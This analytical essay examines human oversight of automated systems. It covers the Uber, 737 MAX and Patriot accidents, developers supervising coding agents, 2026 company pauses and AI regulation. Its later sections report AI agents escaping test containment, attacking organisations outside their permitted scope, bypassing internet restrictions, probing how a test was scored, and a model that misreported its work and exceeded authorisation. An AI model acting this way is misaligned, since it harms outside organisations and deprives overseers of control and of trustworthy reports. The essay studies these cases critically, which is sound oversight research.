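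The biggest difference between laboratory experiments and real work may be that errors are rarer in real work. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of harmful actions in an experiment might therefore catch far fewer in a job where almost everything she sees is harmless.

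Experimenters usually make errors common so that they have enough to measure. Recchia's participants faced a wrong answer on one question in four. If harmful actions were as rare as one in a thousand, a volunteer would have to check about 10,000 actions to see ten harmful ones. At seven minutes each, that would take 29 weeks of full-time work.

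## Accidents and incidents in supervised machines

By March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had driven one loop through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. The operator on duty on the night of March 18 had completed it 73 times in automated mode. The errors she was there to catch were far rarer than in most experiments. When the car made one that night, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

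### A pedestrian in Tempe

The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road at night, away from any crossing. The operator was supposed to watch the road, with her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, had the car's own data and video of the operator's face. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

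| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches its label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency, holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
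| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, because its engineers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crossing. Each time the system changed its label for her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

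At 72 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as that road allowed needs about 53 metres to stop, a distance the car covered in 2.6 seconds. The operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system first registered an emergency, would have come too late for the operator to stop, so she could have prevented the crash only if she was already watching the road.

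Uber had removed most of the other safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in automated mode because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. In autumn 2017, the company had also cut the crew from two people per car to one so that it could run more cars.

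Uber also knew that operators used their phones, having caught 18 of them over about ten months and fired nine. A camera pointed at the operator throughout her shifts, but the NTSB found no evidence that anybody had looked at her recordings before the crash. Afterwards Uber kept Volvo's braking on, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and brought back the second person, which it could have done earlier without any new technology.

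### Ten seconds in a simulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed while their pilots were trying to counteract an automated system, so inattention can't explain the crashes. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when the nose appeared to be too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

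Boeing was counting on pilots to recognise an MCAS failure as a familiar kind of fault and flip two switches to cut the power to the motor that moves part of the tail. But before the first crash, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in official guidance. He had called the result catastrophic. American investigators also found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off, such as a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings.

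The Lion Air captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times before he handed the controls to his first officer, who soon lost control. The flight lasted about 11 minutes, so the pilots had far more than four seconds, but they did not know what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS because Boeing had sent instructions after the first crash, and they flipped the switches. By then the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

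The NTSB objected to the Ethiopian investigators' conclusions. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that the final report should include this. This may be true, but Boeing was asking a lot of pilots. Of the first three crews known to have faced the problem, only one survived. That crew flew the Lion Air plane with the same fault the day before it crashed, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. Instead of relying on pilots, Boeing could have made the software compare the two sensors, as it did in the redesign.

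### One minute in Kuwait

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies the objects on its radar and whose crew decides whether to fire. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They fired, and killed two British airmen in a Tornado returning to base.

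The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

They also had little other information. Most of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not monitor the wider airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two identification signals the aircraft used. The Tornado's equipment for the other had a fault the airmen did not know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world instead of those Iraq had, and was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

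In April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18, which the software had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Two of the 11 targets that American batteries fired on during the war were friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, found that earlier tests had revealed such mistakes, but that operators never learned about them in training. Over 25 years, Patriot had gradually changed from a system that people operated into one that they supervised, but the army had not changed its training or crew selection to match.

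According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. Bainbridge had predicted in 1983 that operators' skills would decline if they seldom practised. Ding (2024) finds that earlier choices by the officials and contractors who decide how the military develops its software were central to the Patriot shootdowns and to three other cases, including an American warship's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

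The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot crews faced nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they also had better information than the crew that shot down a British Tornado had.

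### What Petrov did

People who defend human judgement often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the country's new early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Soviet investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

The story became public in the 1990s through the recollections of Petrov and his former commander, Yuri Votintsev. The two men agree on the false alarm and on what Petrov reported, but Petrov's reasons are known only from his own account. He said that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

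No document shows that Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though many accounts claim he did. He could not launch anything himself, and for a launch to follow, his superiors would have had to believe the satellites without confirmation from radar. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a single warning system could never have triggered a launch. But the Russian government had an obvious reason to say this, and the autumn of 1983 was a dangerous time for a false report, so nobody can say what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

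Even in the modest version of the story, Petrov made a good decision under great pressure. But he was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he had minutes to think and a second source of information. The Patriot crew had been trained to trust their system. Petrov also said that he was filling in for someone else that night and that his colleagues, who were career soldiers, might have reported an attack. If he was right, the correct report may have depended on a change in the rota.

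### Who takes the blame

The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complicated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and this protects the system's reputation. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of an Air France jet that crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

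The aftermath in Tempe fits her description well. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator was charged with negligent homicide the next year, pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023 and received three years' probation. Boeing paid a large settlement, and prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted.

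The Patriot cases fit less well. The American military found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had not been negligent, and it disciplined nobody, the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the inquiry into the F/A-18 did point to operators at two batteries. But the dead pilot's father, a Vietnam veteran, said he did not hold them responsible.

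Elish's idea seems to describe courts and newspapers better than professional investigators. American law does not let the NTSB assign blame, and its report on Tempe is mostly about Uber, although it lists the operator's distraction as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors. The idea can also excuse too much. Uber prohibited phones and the operator could have put hers away, so she was at fault, even though Uber had created a job in which some operator was likely to do something wrong.

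Hindsight makes it harder to divide the blame fairly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. On her first lap that night, the Uber operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the road where the car later hit Herzberg. Investigators studied that earlier lapse, which caused no crash, only because of the later collision.

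Successful supervision also leaves few records. Uber kept records of its camera checks only when they found a violation, so nobody could calculate what share of operators used their phones. The Lion Air captain who landed safely did not mention the switches or the shaking column in his written report. The next crew therefore didn't get the warning they most needed, and researchers would not have known about his success if the plane had not crashed the next day.

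Even when the number of failures is known, the failure rate depends on what that number is divided by. The two aircraft that Patriot crews shot down made up 18 per cent of the targets American batteries fired on, which is the better guide to how far to trust a decision to fire. The risk to aircrews is better measured against all coalition flights, of which about one in 20,000 was shot down this way. Investigators may also disagree about causes even when they have access to the evidence. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

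### Programmers who supervise agents

Studies of ordinary work can fill part of this gap, because they do not start from a disaster. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, all of whom regularly give programming tasks to AI agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study records what the developers said they did, since nobody watched them work or counted the errors they missed.

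They supervised agents mainly before and after the work. Beforehand they split large jobs into small ones, agreed on a plan with the agent and set limits, such as a list of things it may never delete. Afterwards they reviewed the code. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, probably because small jobs finish quickly. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. One reported having to stop an agent and start again because correcting it midway did not work.

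How closely the developers reviewed the code depended on its purpose. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Reviewing took longer than they would have liked because they had not written the code, and because an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others, so they had to check everything again.

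Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers took when checking an agent's work. They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They accepted code because it passed its tests. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. They also trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it and admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

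The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to a job too big to do thoroughly. That is reasonable for small jobs, but each shortcut relies on something that may fail along with the code. An agent can depart from its plan, and some developers let the agent write the tests as well. One developer gave two agents the same task and trusted their answers more if they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes. The study's participants were also enthusiasts at well-funded companies. People who give agents longer jobs, or who know less about software, will probably find supervision harder.

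### Agents outside their limits

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought that their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

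Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's report says that the company discovered on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. A person reading one of the agents' messages every 30 seconds would have needed almost 15 working weeks to read them all, so OpenAI could not have relied on human readers alone.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. Some of the break-ins may therefore have happened about three months before the public heard of them. Anthropic announced a fourth incident in September.

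On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training got around restrictions on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that other OpenAI agents had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI paused some of its work after these incidents.

The remedy depends on whether the model or the test was at fault. If staff leave a test connected to the internet by mistake, a model may attack a real company while doing roughly what they asked. Better checks before each test would prevent many such cases. If a model attacks a target that its instructions ruled out, a better-sealed test protects outsiders but leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the model may behave the same way once customers are using it. Anthropic's break-ins involved a clear mistake by staff. The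 Hugging Face attack was also partly a failure of containment, but 700 agents joined in without any instruction to do so in the test's setup.

The UK AI Security Institute separated the two causes by running a test entirely in simulation. It used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model, without being asked, completed an attack on targets outside its permitted scope. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

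These percentages are not forecasts for ordinary use, because customers get the model with its safeguards on and most don't ask it to hack anything. The comparison between the models is also ambiguous, because the institute's figures cover only completed attacks. The older model may have attempted fewer attacks, or it may have made as many attempts and failed more often.

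## AI developers that delayed training or release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version immediately and two larger ones over the following months. By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay had helped people prepare or that the risk had been small.

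### Promises to pause

In 2023, AI developers began promising to pause development under specified conditions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which followed in December, the company would keep developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was below "critical", the highest of four levels.

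Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, and in 2023 it promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without a full definition of level 4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later pointed out that it had defined which abilities would put a model at level 4, though it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised.

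In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The policy follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, and it makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that developers will cut the most precautions.

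Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused training under its pledge, but it delayed a training run nine months after dropping the pledge. The pledge was a poor predictor of what the company would do.

### What stopped in 2026

Three of the six decisions in the table below concern reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A model is most likely to have tools and a chance to misuse them during this stage.

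| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | The Hugging Face attack; signs that the Astra model was a highly capable hacker | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models with tools | Sales of released models | An agent in training got onto the internet | 11 days |
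| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Further training of the same base model | Poor results in safety tests | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, summer | External tests of hacking ability; riskier reinforcement learning | Releases of new models | Break-ins during hacking tests | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model; general release of some advanced models | Smaller research projects | None; a precaution | At least six weeks |
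| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | Research with older models | None; a precaution | 14 days for each model |

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had also paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. The August pause was bigger, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety.

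OpenAI's pause was narrower than some reports suggested. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that OpenAI had paused "much of its model development". OpenAI's account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes pausing reinforcement learning and work in research clusters that did not yet meet new security rules, but does not mention any pause in pretraining.

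The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored work needs. With a fixed number of chips, that cuts the amount of monitored work by a sixth. The monitoring has no end date, whereas a two-week pause takes up about 4 per cent of one year.

On 1 September OpenAI gave Astra its "critical" rating for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks, is dated 3 September, the day the release began and 16 days after the company announced its pause. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so OpenAI could argue that the remaining risk was below "critical".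 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework by then. The changes it announced were mostly stricter, including more monitoring during training, but OpenAI's promise is weaker than it seemed in 2023 if the company can rewrite a threshold when a model reaches it.

### When the September pause ended

OpenAI's September pause in training ended on 1 October. It lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began on 20 September, the day the agent got onto the internet. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

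OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sealed environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

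The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The most important question about the pause is whether OpenAI met its own condition for ending it, and the public has only the company's word that it did.

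OpenAI paused its largest training run in August because it wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended. This condition was also hard to check, because OpenAI gave no score that the model had to reach. The company restarted the run ten days later.

### A model that misreported its work

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and that it sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what people had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involved a trade-off.

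OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model, but it is a doubtful case of restraint. Customers would not want a programming assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI may not have given up a product it could have sold for long. The timing did hurt OpenAI, since the decision came on the eve of its developer conference and on the day Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI plans to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

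### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic disclosed its summer halts on 31 August, in a post about its alignment and security work. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so the halts evidently did not stop finished models from reaching customers.

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is different because it concerns pretraining, the stage that Barnett considers the best place to stop. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Dario Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic also limited internal use of one model while testing continued, and postponed the general release of some advanced systems that had not met its standards. It had announced two other systems, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three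 weeks before the delay.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and more than 100 others are now joining them, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This may slow the company for longer than the six-week delay, since these people were building models before.

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to using a new model for research that would make future models more capable. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the new model's advantage over it. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

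### Later, or less capable?

None of these decisions set a maximum capability, which would be like fitting a smaller engine in the fast car from the earlier example. The training pauses were like postponing the car's launch, and the restrictions on Astra's hacking work like a speed governor.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, but progressing more slowly than would otherwise be possible, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

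A company that waits six weeks to start pretraining can use the time to install more chips and finish research on better methods, so the model it starts in January may be more capable than the one it would have started in November. The model's release may be delayed by the full six weeks, by less, or not at all, depending on how much other work the company finishes during the wait.

Outsiders would struggle to measure the effect of delays this short. At the recent pace of about 16 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, 11 days of progress amount to half a point and six weeks to nearly two points. Epoch's figure for OpenAI's older o1 model differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its tables. The September pause would therefore barely show in the index even if it had set OpenAI back the full 11 days.

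### Safety and the other explanations

A company would probably say it was delaying a model for safety whatever its real reason, so the timing and content of the decision are better evidence than the announcement. OpenAI's pauses fit the safety explanation well, because they followed its agents' escapes and the company spent the time on containment and monitoring. Greg Brockman, its president, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But a company whose agents keep breaking into other organisations has to fix the problem even if it cares only about itself.

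A good part of Anthropic's delay is due to work on preventing theft. Mathur reports that the company has built restricted computing clusters to keep hackers from stealing its model weights, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This is safety work, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. It also protects Anthropic's most valuable property and its trade secrets, so the company would not have to choose between safety and its commercial interests.

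The evidence that liability concerns led to the pause is circumstantial. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and has asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any that suffered harm might sue. There is no public evidence that lawyers asked for a pause, though a cautious lawyer would surely have favoured one.

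OpenAI's explanation for not going public is weaker than its explanation for the pauses. Altman told Fortune that 2026 would be an unwise time to go public, given everything happening in safety. But *The New York Times* had reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI did not intend to list in 2026. Its sources said the leadership had decided this after the listing of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares rose sharply on the first day and then fell below their starting price, according to Sega's *Ръководителят на OpenAI не отрече, че ИИ може да унищожи човечеството*. If that report is right, safety concerns did not cause the decision, though they may have confirmed it.

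On balance, Anthropic's share listing seems a poor explanation for the delay. The company listed on 19 November and raised a record $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei published his essay 11 days later. A company trying to impress buyers would have published it before the sale, although the prospectus had already disclosed a delay. A reputation for caution could still help the share price, but so could a new model, and Amodei acknowledges "costly delays" in the essay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

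Anthropic has partly admitted that it aims to influence regulation. Amodei says the company's voluntary steps show that it believes in the principles he wants in law. Critics suspect that leading companies want rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this, which economists call regulatory capture. Testing and auditing do tend to cost a small company more in proportion to its revenue. But his proposals would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and would leave it liable for harm even if it had followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to request either provision.

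### Too little, or unnecessary

Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, after OpenAI's August pause. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post reproduced in am730's *OpenAI據報擬放慢研發AI 阿特曼冀業界跟隨*. He accused them of racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with people's lives.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who covers AI in his newsletter thezvi, objects to the strategy behind Anthropic's steps. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that for this to work, Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to superintelligence, and that doing so encourages its rivals to move faster. He also considers the standards at the "top" woefully inadequate.

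Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. This seems the more serious objection, because the promise works only if the company detects the danger, and OpenAI's tests before release had already missed failures that appeared when its staff used a model.

Others think the steps are unnecessary. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down, even though Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". They could point out that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei concedes. He replies that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet.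 Amodei sees unreleased models, but he gives no calculation for this forecast.

In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not do much to deceive people or attack computers, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. He thinks today's models give them plenty. By this argument, a pause is only as useful as the work done during it, and the 11 days in September look more useful than their length suggests because OpenAI's agents found real holes in its defences.

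### What rivals did in the meantime

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI restarted. Companies prepare such releases for months, so the timing doesn't prove that either company took advantage of the pause.

Google is the closest comparison case. On 18 September, KTVU reports, it disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May. It announced Gemini 4 twelve days later, though it restricted access to the model at first, which may itself have been a precaution. A fair comparison would need two companies with similar models and similar incidents, only one of which paused, and would have to follow both for much longer than a few weeks. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the pause from other differences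 between the companies.

Both companies say that holding back hurts their competitive position, but neither has published an estimate of how much. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time when only a few months separate the leading American companies and when Chinese models are, according to Mathur, generally 6 to 12 months behind. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a full six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead. That would be a real sacrifice, but Anthropic would still be ahead, so the delay would not show whether it would hold back if it were behind.

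According to a Bloomberg report relayed by am730, Altman told staff in early September that OpenAI might slow down and that he hoped other companies would join, though some might not agree. OpenAI has since complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Its own pause left those companies with similar uncertainty. OpenAI disclosed the pause within five days but took 22 days to disclose that it had resumed. A rival that had paused in response and waited for that announcement before resuming would have lost about three weeks.

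## Laws and proposed ceilings on AI capability

A legal limit on AI capability that bound every developer would spare a cautious company from having to guess whether its rivals were being cautious too. Existing laws require companies to supervise some systems, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they let each company decide how capable a model to build.

### What the law requires now

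The European Union's AI Act probably contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. The overseer should also stay aware of automation bias. When a system recognises a face at a distance, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

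None of this applies yet. Companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, it moved the deadline to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, doubts that such duties do much good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Worse, Green argues, a duty of oversight can legitimise a flawed system. An agency that could not defend an unreliable algorithm on its merits can point to the official who checks it, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits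 the decision and that staff can oversee it, and then to seek public approval.

The Act also sets standards for accuracy and data, so the human overseer required by Article 14 is not the only safeguard. But the article does not expressly require anyone to plant errors, as experimenters do, and count how many the overseers catch. Without such a test, a company could formally comply even if its overseer catches very few errors.

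The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But these orders concern the European market, and a company that withdrew a model there could probably still use it in California to build the next one.

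According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), rules about uses of AI and rules about models both have drawbacks. Supporters of rules about uses want to leave developers free to experiment, but these rules can be as burdensome as rules about models, and they fall first on the many organisations that use AI. The Carnegie paper argues for regulating the few companies at the frontier themselves, whatever model they are training.

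American states have mostly chosen to require transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require the largest developers to report serious incidents and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York sets a 72-hour deadline for the incident reports. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, SB 315, which also requires outside audits. An auditor can check whether a company follows its plan, but the company may have written a plan that is easy to follow. Mowshowitz complains on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one.

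The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed this ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds the same pattern across the country, with the strictest bills failing and modest ones that resemble what companies already do becoming law.

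Anthropic supported the laws in all three states. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He now wants binding rules because he thinks the risks are clear enough.

Congress has passed no such rules. In June, President Trump signed an order on reviewing new models, but cooperation is voluntary. PPC Land reports that, after industry objections, the government's time to review a model fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 in the signed version. According to Fortune (2026), Trump had told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

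The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too, and a company that ignored it would break no law. Trump and six companies signed it in September, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies are also supposed to ensure their models don't hack into systems unintentionally, which OpenAI's agents had done two months before the signing. The accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing.

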